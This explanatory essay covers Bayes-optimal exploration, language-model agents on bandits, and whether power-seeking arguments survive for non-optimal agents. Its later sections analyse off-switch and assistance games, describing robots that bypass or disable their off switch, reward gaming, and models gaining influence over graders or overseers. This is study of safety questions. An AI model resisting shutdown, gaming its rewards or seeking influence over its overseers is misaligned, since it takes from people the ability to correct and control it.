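Some networks have learned to act almost Bayes-optimally although nobody programmed them to update beliefs. Pedro Ortega and colleagues explained in 2019 why training across many tasks can have this effect. In this kind of training, each episode uses a new task drawn from a fixed distribution, and the network remembers what has happened in the episode. Training adjusts the network to increase its average reward across tasks, which is the expected reward under a prior equal to the task distribution. Perfect training would therefore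 produce the Bayes-optimal policy. For example, a network trained on many lever machines, half of them with a good new lever, would earn the most by inspecting first.

In 2020, Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues compared trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents on prediction tasks and small bandit problems, for which they could calculate the ideal behaviour. The networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents. The internal states of the two were similar enough that one kind of agent could approximately simulate the other.

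These cases are favourable because the Gittins index already solves discounted bandits with independent arms quickly. The 2019 explanation describes the best possible result of training, but not how long training takes to reach it. On the switch problem, training would require the same NP-hard search as any other method.

For larger problems, engineers often replace planning over beliefs with a bonus for information. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a bonus based on how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs fades to zero as the agent becomes certain. Other bonuses can keep attracting an agent to outcomes that are merely random. But in the lever example, pulling the new lever reveals as much as inspecting it. Both actions get the same bonus, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to prefer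 inspecting, which cannot break the machine.

### How language-model agents explore

Recent tests suggest that language models explore too little without special training. The tests usually compare them with UCB (upper confidence bound), the bandit rule on which UCT is based.

In an experiment in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had to delegate work to one of two other agents in each of 50 rounds, without knowing which was better. Over 30 runs, UCB mostly chose the better one and occasionally checked the other. The language-model agents usually settled on one within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one.

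*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports similar behaviour with two slot machines, both when one paid out 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, and when both paid out 25 per cent of the time. Adding randomness to the models' output changed how their behaviour looked but not the underlying strategy. When the machines were equal, this habit did not reduce the models' expected earnings, because every way of playing earns the same on average.

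*When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that language models trained on bandit problems performed about as well as UCB and posterior sampling, even on problems that differed from those in training. Models trained by reinforcement learning to imitate UCB often outperformed it because they gave up on an option sooner after a few bad results. The paper treats this as a warning that a strategy with a good average score can still be fragile.

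Giving up early is sometimes the right choice, though. Suppose an agent knows that one arm succeeds 60 per cent of the time and considers every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely for the other. With four rounds left, it should try the unknown arm, which leads to an average of 2.43 successes, compared with 2.40 from staying with the known arm. With three rounds left, it should stay with the known arm, because trying the unknown one lowers the average from 1.80 to 1.78. The standard version of UCB ignores the number of rounds left, so a model that beats it by exploring less may be closer to Bayes-optimal play.

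Only a comparison with the Bayes-optimal policy can show whether an agent's behaviour reflects good judgement or a harmful habit. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compares language models with UCB and posterior sampling, and *DORA Explorer* (2026) adds simple greedy rules to the comparison. *DORA Explorer* also counts the runs in which an agent never picks the best arm in the second half. A Bayes-optimal agent can also fail this way after an unlucky start, as Kolter and Ng's example showed.

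An exact comparison is feasible for small bandits. With two arms that each either succeed or fail, and 50 rounds, there are 316,251 possible combinations of success and failure counts, which a laptop can evaluate in seconds. With five arms there are about 75 billion, and with ten about $1.6\times10^{17}$.

### Training a reasoning model to switch strategies

Developers often train reasoning models on questions with known answers and reward them for correct ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, point out that a model can earn full reward by memorising the answers, so training need not teach it to try an approach, notice that it has failed and switch to another. When they limited responses to 32 tokens (short pieces of text), the model learned to give the answer without reasoning. Its accuracy in training still matched that of a model allowed up to 1,024 tokens, but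 it did much worse on new questions.

Their theorem uses a tree of choices. The agent starts at the root, chooses one of two branches, and then chooses one of two leaves. One of the four leaves, chosen uniformly at random, gives a reward of 1. An agent that always follows the same path succeeds with probability 1/4. An agent that remembers which leaves have failed can go back and try the others until it succeeds. With $d$ levels, counting the root, there are $2^{d-1}$ leaves. The agent with a fixed path then succeeds with probability $1/2^{d-1}$, while the agent with a memory still succeeds with certainty, so the ratio of their success probabilities grows exponentially with $d$.

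This gap takes many attempts to appear. With 11 levels there are 1,024 leaves, and the agent with a memory has to try 512 of them on average. The gap also depends on the agent without memory repeating itself. If that agent instead returned to the root after each failure and chose at random, it would find the reward within 1,024 attempts about 63 per cent of the time. Posterior sampling would do as well as the Bayes-optimal policy here, because visiting a leaf is the only way to learn about it. The example shows that remembering failures helps, but it does not involve the harder part of Bayes-adaptive planning, which is recognising that an action like inspection is worthwhile only for what it reveals.

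The training method, Bayes-Adaptive RL for LLM Reasoning (BARL), treats each candidate answer to a question as a hypothesis. The model generates five attempts, and their answers, together with the correct one, form the list. BARL then scores each step $a_t$ of the reasoning by a weighted average over the list, with weights proportional to the last two factors:

$$\sum_i Q_i(s_t,a_t)\;\pi(y_i\mid s_t)\prod_{t'<t}e^{-\beta\,|r_{t'}-r_i(s_{t'},a_{t'})|}$$

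Here $Q_i$ is the value of the step if answer $y_i$ is correct, and $\pi(y_i\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model would give that answer if it stopped now. The reward $r$ for a step is the amount by which the step raises the model's probability of giving the right answer. The last factor lowers the weight of an answer if the rewards expected under it differ from those observed, and $\beta$ controls how strong this effect is.

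In a toy task, a small network had to write the symbol in its prompt three times in a row within 29 steps. It saw only the symbols 0 and 1 in training, and the test used 2. The network given ordinary training memorised 000 and 111 and did badly on the test. The network trained with BARL learned to try new triplets after old ones failed, and 29 steps are just enough to try all 27 possible triplets of the three symbols.

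The gains on real mathematics questions were small. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | Reward for the final answer only | Added reward for progress | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

The saving in computation was larger. In tests on the smallest model, BARL reached the same accuracy as training on final answers alone with up to 50 per cent fewer tokens. Zhang and colleagues found little connection between how often a model reconsidered its reasoning and how well it performed. The untrained model reconsidered more often than the one trained with BARL but performed worse.

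### How efficiently models choose experiments

Choosing scientific experiments is a Bayes-adaptive problem on a realistic scale, because each experiment uses part of a limited budget and changes what the researcher believes. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data. The system under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed second system wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics processor. The standard for comparison was the best human attempt at each problem, drawn from 24 experts who worked under the same conditions, at least two per problem.

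The main measure is the multiplier, which is the expert's computing time divided by the model's computing time to reach the same score. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 15 months since 2023.

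Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the best human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

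These results support the view that training can exploit the structure of real problems, and they suggest what some of that structure is. None of 540 submissions that the models chose as final answers had a component new to the literature, nor did any of the experts' submissions. The problems reward skilled use of known methods and give quick, reliable feedback. They also contain no serious traps, because a failed experiment uses computing time but the researcher keeps the best earlier result.

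### What would settle the dispute

A multiplier of 2.3 compares a model with people, and both may be far from Bayes-optimal. Nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal policy for choosing experiments in AI research, so how far either falls short of it is unknown. Researchers can measure the shortfall exactly on small bandit problems, but success there is weak evidence about performance on larger problems.

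A designer can build large problems whose best value is known in advance. For example, the designer could choose settings for 200 switches at random, write only clauses that these settings satisfy, and give the agent the clauses but not the settings. The Bayes-optimal policy is then certain to start the machine, and the designer knows this without having to solve the formula. Testing trained agents on problems with increasing numbers of switches would show how their shortfall from the best value grows. Formulas built this way are sometimes easy to solve, so the tests should include some that the best existing solvers fail to solve.

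Researchers could also remove the structure that makes planning tractable one piece at a time, by making levers interact, making feedback less informative or adding traps. If Kwisthout and colleagues are right, performance should hold up until the last known source of tractability is removed, and then fall. If it did not fall, the agents would be exploiting structure that theorists have not yet identified.

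Neither kind of test would show how often AI systems face hard problems in use. To find out, researchers would have to measure the structure of real tasks, for instance by estimating Hsu and colleagues' covering number for the beliefs an agent reaches while it works.

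## Do arguments that AI will seek power survive when agents are not optimal?

According to many arguments about AI risk, systems with very different goals would all try to keep running and gain resources. A common reply is that these arguments describe ideal agents, which nobody can build. Whether this reply works depends on the version of the argument, because some versions assume far more rationality than others.

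### Means that a limited agent can recognise

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would, by default, have incentives to preserve themselves, keep their current goals and acquire resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of π has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it will calculate more digits if it keeps running.

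An agent can follow this reasoning without finding the best plan. It only has to notice that a means is useful, and Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to notice. He doesn't require the agent to have coherent probabilities either. An agent that never expects to meet a bookmaker who could exploit incoherent probabilities loses little by having them, and it saves the effort of fixing them.

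Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, give a mathematical version of the argument. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent cares about the final state of some of them. Suppose it is indifferent to one region but could build solar panels there that soon generate as much energy as it took to make them. If the agent has the energy to spare, adding the panels to a plan that leaves the region alone never makes the plan worse. The agent in the model always picks the best feasible plan, but this result is only a comparison of two plans, so it holds for mediocre plans too. A limited agent could therefore use it as a rule of thumb, though it has a positive reason to build the panels only if it has some use for the extra energy.

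Limits on computation strengthen the argument that AI will seek computing power. AIXI would gain nothing from a faster computer, because its definition puts no limit on computation. Marvin Minsky imagined an AI that turned the Earth into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Only an agent with limited computing power has a reason to do that.

General-purpose resources can also replace planning. Chess programs that can't search to the end of the game count pieces instead, because pieces are useful in most positions. Suppose an agent earns $20 for opening a door, and one of ten keys fits. Each key costs $1. An agent with unlimited computation works out which key fits, buys it and makes $19. A limited agent can't work this out in time. It makes $1 on average if it buys one key at random and $10 if it buys all ten, so it does best by buying ten times as many keys as the ideal agent.

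This effect requires some foresight. An agent that compares only immediate rewards never inspects the lever machine, and for the same reason it will not give up reward today for keys it can use tomorrow, unless training has already rewarded it for collecting keys.

### The theorem about optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a formal version for MDPs. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

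$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best achievable value from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and the average is over many reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent can no longer influence it, and the fraction in front converts a total into an average per step.

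Suppose a robot has three possible states: room 1, room 2 and off. It can stay in either room, move between them or switch itself off permanently. Each state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A robot that is off gets the reward for that state, which is 1/2 on average. A very patient robot in room 1 can end up in the state with the highest reward, and the highest of three draws averages 3/4. The robot therefore has more power in room 1 than when it is off.

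If the three rewards are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them to the robot's three states. Being off gets the 10 in two of them, so the optimal policy switches the robot off in two cases and keeps it on in four. Turner and colleagues' main result generalises this to agents that maximise average reward. They consider every way of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states. For any reward function, if the agent could settle in at least one state other than off, ending up elsewhere is optimal in at least as many of these rearrangements as ending up off. With 99 alternatives and no tied rewards, being off is best in only 1 per cent of the rearrangements.

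The hardness theorems do not undermine this result in its own setting, because planning in a known MDP takes polynomial time. They become a problem when one applies the result to a world with hidden states or unknown rules. Turner and colleagues leave partially observable environments and suboptimal policies to future work, and say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Even in an MDP, gaining power can be a detour, and in one of their examples the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

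In an appendix, they show that an agent's limits can reverse which option gives it more power. Going left can lead to either of two final states, both easy to reach. Going right can lead to any of three, but two of them each require one exact action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. With random rewards as before, an optimal agent has more power on the right, 3/4 against 2/3. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find those two states, so its power on the right is only 1/2, and it has more power on the left.

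### Whether the optimum is worth studying

The AI researcher Richard Ngo told Alex Turner, the theorem's lead author, that safety researchers should not think about optimal policies at all. Ngo argued that the optimal policy in anything like the real world is impossibly complex and needs infinite computation, which makes it a different phenomenon from intelligence. He said that an optimal human brain, for example, would probably contain vast knowledge from birth, but that this doesn't help predict what people do. He also said he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, but was confident that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world.

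Turner answered that researchers have to understand optimal behavior before they can understand departures from it, just as a physicist might first model a cow as a sphere and then add the details that matter. Ngo replied that assuming optimality is like giving the cow infinite mass, so the model would predict that it swallows the hill instead of rolling down it.

Turner then distinguished a bad use of the theorem from a better one. Suppose the laws of physics gave unlimited power to anyone who performed some extremely convoluted series of actions. Optimal agents would perform it, but real agents would never discover it, so the theorem would not predict their behavior. The theorem is more relevant to whether real agents would avoid shutdown. People can already see that most goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps running, so a capable agent that is far from optimal can see it too.

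Years later, Turner wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that ignoring the point had been a serious error. Turner still thought we could learn something interesting from the theorems about agents that plan using internally represented goals.

Turner's distinction between the two uses still holds despite this concession. Intractability invalidates predictions that depend on plans nobody could find, but has little effect on predictions that depend on obvious plans. Ngo also objected, for reasons unrelated to computation, that the goals training produces may be very different from the reward functions in the theorem. For instance, neural networks might learn to follow rules and be bad at learning to pursue outcomes.

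### Agents that can be pointed at different goals

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. They study any procedure that takes a setting $\theta$, such as a reward function, and selects each set of outcomes $X$ with some probability $p(X\mid\theta)$. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes $A$ to outcomes $B$ if, for every setting that favours $A$, there are $n$ rearrangements of the setting that favour $B$. Rearrangements of different settings must not coincide. Each setting that favours $A$ then has $n$ counterparts of its own that favour $B$, so among all rearrangements of a given setting

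$$\#\{\theta: p(B\mid\theta)>p(A\mid\theta)\}\;\ge\; n\cdot\#\{\theta: p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\}$$

For the robot, $A$ is being off and $B$ is ending up in a room. One can swap the reward for being off with the reward for either room, so $n=2$. The table gives the probability that the robot stays on under four procedures. The noisy chooser picks each outcome with probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$, and the satisficer picks at random among outcomes with a reward of at least 3. Each row covers two of the six reward assignments.

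| Reward for being off | Maximiser | Minimiser | Noisy chooser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | Almost 100% | 100% |

The first three procedures, even the minimiser, which picks the worst outcome, favour staying on in four of the six assignments. The satisficer favours staying on in two and is indifferent in the other four, which still satisfies the theorem.

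Even a procedure that ignores rewards and picks one of the three outcomes at random meets this condition, because two of the outcomes leave it on and so it stays on two times out of three. It does this without making any effort to avoid shutdown. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect an agent to resist being switched off, unless the agent is also good at getting the outcomes it selects.

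Turner and Tadepalli use the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* to illustrate how retargetability is connected to skill. Suppose the agent's reward depends on the items it holds at the end. The learning algorithm DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it leave. An algorithm that has explored three more rooms will stay if the key in the first room is worth more than a sword elsewhere, and leave if the sword is worth more, so swapping the two values redirects it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable. In 2022 they wrote that existing agents were not dangerous because those agents could not learn such complex sequences of actions.

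If gaining power takes a plan that training cannot find, intractability weakens the argument, because no reward function will produce an agent that carries out that plan. But this protects people only from plans that are hard to find, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve.

### Whether agents become more rational

One defense of the ideal-agent model is that AI systems will become more and more like ideal agents. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, calls this idea convergent rationality in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* and doubts that it holds in general. An image classifier could reach perfect accuracy by changing its test data so that every picture belonged to the same class. In Krueger's experience, classifiers trained in the ordinary way do not attempt this, even when they have the opportunity.

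Krueger suspects that imperfect agents will sometimes make themselves more rational, but that self-improvement may have limits, just as repeatedly adding one never reaches infinity. Outside pressures such as competition or random changes might still push agents past these limits.

One commenter replied that even a small probability of convergent rationality would have most of the same practical implications, so any safety strategy that assumes it is false needs strong evidence. Another noted that people will deliberately build agents that pursue outcomes because they want things done in the real world, whether or not other systems become such agents by themselves.

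Krueger does not think the danger depends on the answer. AI systems could have many cognitive biases, as people do, and still be capable enough to outcompete humanity.

### From useful means to dangerous goals

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets aside whether AI systems behave like optimisers and asks what would follow if power were useful to them. Even if power would help many agents reach their goals, it does not follow that they will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad in many ways, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught. The argument for existential catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power even to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

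Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues prove a theorem about avoiding shutdown but only conjecture the stronger claim that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. An agent could also use power, as they define it, to help people or save whales.

A second objection uses an imaginary place called Dreamland, a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the robot had ten dream states besides its two rooms, one of the dream states would be the best of the twelve in 10 out of 12 cases. By the theorem's logic, designers could make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. But the count depends on which differences the agent cares about. If the robot values all ten dream states equally, it has only three distinct options, and Dreamland is best in a third of cases.

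A defender of the theorem can accept this and count only those differences. In the *Montezuma's Revenge* example, Turner and Tadepalli rearrange the values of four kinds of item instead of every possible screen. But this requires knowing something about the agent's goals, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such knowledge.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not rearranged versions of them. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could also have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most rearrangements of that person's values favour a crime, but that doesn't mean the person came close to committing one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They write that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

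Thorstad thinks that language models understand morality well enough to make extreme mistakes less likely. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows the model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do after training that rewarded results.

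In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for resources to promote a goal. On the most promising account, an action promotes a goal only relative to an alternative, by making success more likely than the alternative would. Acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal compared with acquiring none, but agents rarely face that choice. The concern about AI seeking power depends on the claim that extreme resources promote almost any goal better than moderate ones do, which Sharadin argues is false. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is just as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

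A possible reply in Bostrom's paper is that an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips could use additional resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. A maximiser would never stop checking as long as using resources had no relevant downside for it, because each check makes success slightly more certain.

Unlike the basic case for instrumental convergence, this reply depends on strict maximisation. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake, and each check halves that chance. If each check uses time or effort that the agent values as much as a 0.01 per cent chance of success, a maximiser should stop after six checks. A satisficer might not check at all. Bostrom expects advanced technology to make resources extremely cheap, which would make more checks worthwhile, but each check would still bring half the benefit of the one before.

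The reply is unnecessary for open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, because more resources can always help with those. Whether AI systems will have such goals is an empirical question that can't be answered with complexity theory.

### Inconsistent errors and gamed rewards

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) approaches the question through the errors that AI systems make. It divides error into two parts:

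$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that always answers 110 has an average squared error of 100, all from bias. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. Failures that come mostly from bias look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, while those that come mostly from variance look more like industrial accidents. In an artificial test environment, variance made up a growing share of the error as models got larger, and eventually most of it.

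If this pattern held for an agent's choices, some kinds of power-seeking would be less likely. Suppose the robot's rewards were shuffled every day and it treated each day's rewards as permanent. It would prefer to be off on one day in three, so the chance that it was still running after ten days would be under 2 per cent. Changing goals would affect resource gathering less, because money is useful to an agent whatever it wants that day. A model that answers hard questions inconsistently may still be consistent about something as simple as whether to stay on.

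Another argument for AI takeover starts from systematic errors and does not require an ideal agent. Training rewards whatever scores well, which may not be what the designers wanted. Thorstad describes an agent that was supposed to keep tomatoes watered and was penalised for every dry plant it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad considers such cases weak evidence about advanced systems because many involve very simple agents.

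Intractability may make agents more likely to game their rewards. When a task is hard to do well but its score is easy to fake, a limited search is more likely to find a way to fake the score than a way to do the task. To go from cheating on tasks to taking control, a model would also have to learn that influence over its graders, or over the people who could stop it, is another way to score well. Such influence is useful for almost any score, and a model could learn this without being close to optimal.

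## What safety designs based on Bayesian agents lose when planning is approximate

Several proposals for making AI safe rest on a proof that a Bayes-optimal agent would choose to behave well, and some also assume that the people around it choose well. Arguments about the risk of power-seeking only require that some systems infer that staying on is useful. A safety guarantee must meet a stricter standard, because it has to hold for the system that engineers actually build, including its approximations.

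### The off-switch calculation

In an assistance game, a human and a machine both want to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. The machine therefore has a reason to watch the human, ask questions and accept correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study the simplest case in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot considering an action can take it at once without consulting the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

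Suppose the action is worth 2 if the human wants it and −3 if not, and the robot thinks the human wants it with probability 0.7. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. In general, if the action's value is $U$ and the human lets it proceed with probability $\pi(U)$, the robot's incentive to wait is

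$$\Delta=\mathbb E[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb E[U],0\}$$

which is 0.9 here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help and might harm.

Real people make mistakes. In one standard model, the human approves an action of value $U$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-U})$, and so approves the good action 88 per cent of the time and the bad one 5 per cent of the time.

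| Robot's probability that the human wants the action | Act at once | Wait for a rational human | Wait for an error-prone human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 1.19 |
| 0.95 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 1.67 |

If an action is 95 per cent likely to be good, the robot should bypass the error-prone human, who would lose more by blocking good actions than they would save by stopping bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But suppose the evidence supports a probability of only 70 per cent and the robot's approximate inference gives 95. The robot still bypasses the human, who then gets an average payoff of 0.5 instead of 1.19.

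Approximate planning can also reverse the robot's choice when its beliefs are correct and the human is rational. If the action has a 95 per cent chance of being wanted, waiting is better by only 0.15, and this advantage comes entirely from the 5 per cent of cases where the action is unwanted. If the robot estimates the two values from 20 simulated runs, there is a 36 per cent chance that none includes such a case. Waiting then looks no better than acting, and even a slight delay makes it look worse. A planner guaranteed to come within 0.2 of the best value could disable its off switch here without violating the guarantee.

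Waiting, like inspecting the lever machine, is not worthwhile for an agent that treats one hypothesis as certain. A robot that used posterior sampling would act at once if it drew "wanted" and switch itself off if it drew "unwanted", so it would never wait if waiting took any time.

Designers cannot fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that an under-confident robot is ineffective. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a robot that learns what a person wants from comparisons, such as which of two risottos tastes better. They also find that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility. The exact posterior in their model is lopsided, so they replace it with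 a bell curve to make the calculation manageable. The robot's incentive to defer then depends on how well the curve's width matches the robot's true uncertainty.

Even exact planning does not always produce deference. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the human knows which of two operating systems is running, and only the assistant knows which one the code suits. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the best average payoff is 1. If it asks only when the code is for the newer system, and otherwise runs it without asking, the average is 1.75. The human is perfectly rational, but cannot tell from the question alone whether the code will work. They also show that giving the human more information can make the optimal assistant defer less.

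Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn our actual preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites an alternative that does not rely on uncertainty about the goal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that has incomplete preferences and is neutral between running for a longer and a shorter time.

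### Why two planners are harder than one

Most collaborations involve more than one question. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the general assistance game, in which a human and a robot act repeatedly. Under the best pair of policies, the human may teach while the robot learns.

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues prove in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best joint policy for two agents with separate observations is complete for NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in exponential time. NEXP is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem in general, even if P equals NP.

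Their reduction uses a tiling puzzle. A board might have $2^{100}$ squares on each side, with rules about which tiles may be neighbours. The environment picks two squares at random, tells each agent the location of one, and asks each which tile belongs there. If the squares coincide or touch, the two answers must be compatible. The agents cannot communicate, so they can be sure of never losing only if they agree beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole board. The environment has too few states to store both locations, so it stores one randomly chosen bit of each, then makes the agents repeat their locations and penalises them if either answer contradicts a stored bit.

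An assistance game avoids this difficulty because the human's only private information is the goal, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact to turn the game into a POMDP with one hidden state for each pair of visible state and possible goal. Each action in this POMDP specifies what the robot does and what the human would do under every possible goal. If a human and a robot cook together and each can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing, there are 64 such actions for two possible recipes and about 4 million for ten. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the number to the robot's own four. Once the robot's future responses are fixed, a computer can calculate the human's best action for each goal directly. The method also works for a human who makes mistakes, if the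 robot knows how likely each mistake is.

If the human's behaviour is fixed and the state is visible, the robot faces a BAMDP whose hypotheses are the human's possible goals. The human's reactions can serve as test results in Conitzer and Sandholm's guessing game, so exact planning is still PSPACE-hard.

Assistance games also assume that human and machine start with the same prior. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops this assumption and finds that, even if both sides have unlimited computing power, the number of messages they need to reach agreement can grow in proportion to the number of possible task states, which is about a billion for a task with thirty yes-or-no features.

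### What approximate assistants can do

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in a game based on Minecraft without showing the assistant the plans. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, so the assistant cannot consider each one. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose actions.

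A simulated person needed 245 building actions to build a house alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about a quarter of it. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved only about four actions. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player broke a misplaced block, AssistanceZero often removed similar mistakes.

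The results show that approximate planning can be useful in a very large assistance game. They are weaker evidence about safety, because players can undo any misplaced block and the game has no off switch. An approximation can also change an agent's incentives. Before developing AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues tried a training shortcut that made learning easier by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the human from acting.

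A simplified model of the human can make a robot impossible to correct in time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Someone who wants the first shape has to put the next block on the side, while someone who wants the second can put it on the side or on top. A robot that assumes people ignore it treats a block on the side as only twice as likely under the first goal as under the second. If it started with probability $b$ on the first goal, it updates to $2b/(1+b)$. With $b=0.3$ this is 0.46, so the robot completes the second shape, and nothing the person does can stop it. A robot that expects people to choose informative moves becomes certain of the first goal, because someone who wanted the second would have put the block on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a limited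 class of games, this kind of reasoning is exactly optimal and takes only one round of calculation.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study an assistant that suggests changes, such as edits to code, to users who find large changes hard to evaluate. The user accepts a proposal with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(\Delta V-\rho\,g(d))}}$$

where $\Delta V$ is the improvement, $d$ is the size of the change, $g$ converts size into difficulty, $\rho$ measures how much difficulty deters the user, and $\kappa$ is how decisively the user responds. They prove that the proposal that reveals most about $\rho$ is one the user will probably reject. With $\kappa=1$, $\rho=0.5$, $\Delta V=d$ and $g(d)=d^2$, the user is as likely to accept as to reject a change of size 2, but the most informative change has a size of about 3, which the user accepts only about 17 per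 cent of the time.

An assistant that maximises immediate acceptance misses such proposals. Zhu and colleagues' planner looks two steps ahead, far enough to detect their value, and it did better in simulations where evaluation was the main difficulty. However well or badly the assistant plans, the user keeps control by rejecting proposals, which leaves everything as it was, provided the user can recognise the harmful ones.

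### Inferring goals from people who are not optimal planners

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person as a reward function together with a planner that turns rewards into behaviour. Any behaviour fits many such pairs. Someone who always pulls the safe lever might value exactly those pulls and plan perfectly, hate them and always choose the worst option, or want nothing and act from habit. Observing more of the same behaviour cannot distinguish these explanations, because they all predict it.

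A preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that all three explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing the reward in the true explanation, and having the planner minimise instead of maximise, also gives an explanation of similar complexity. Without further assumptions, whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the maximum under some possible reward function.

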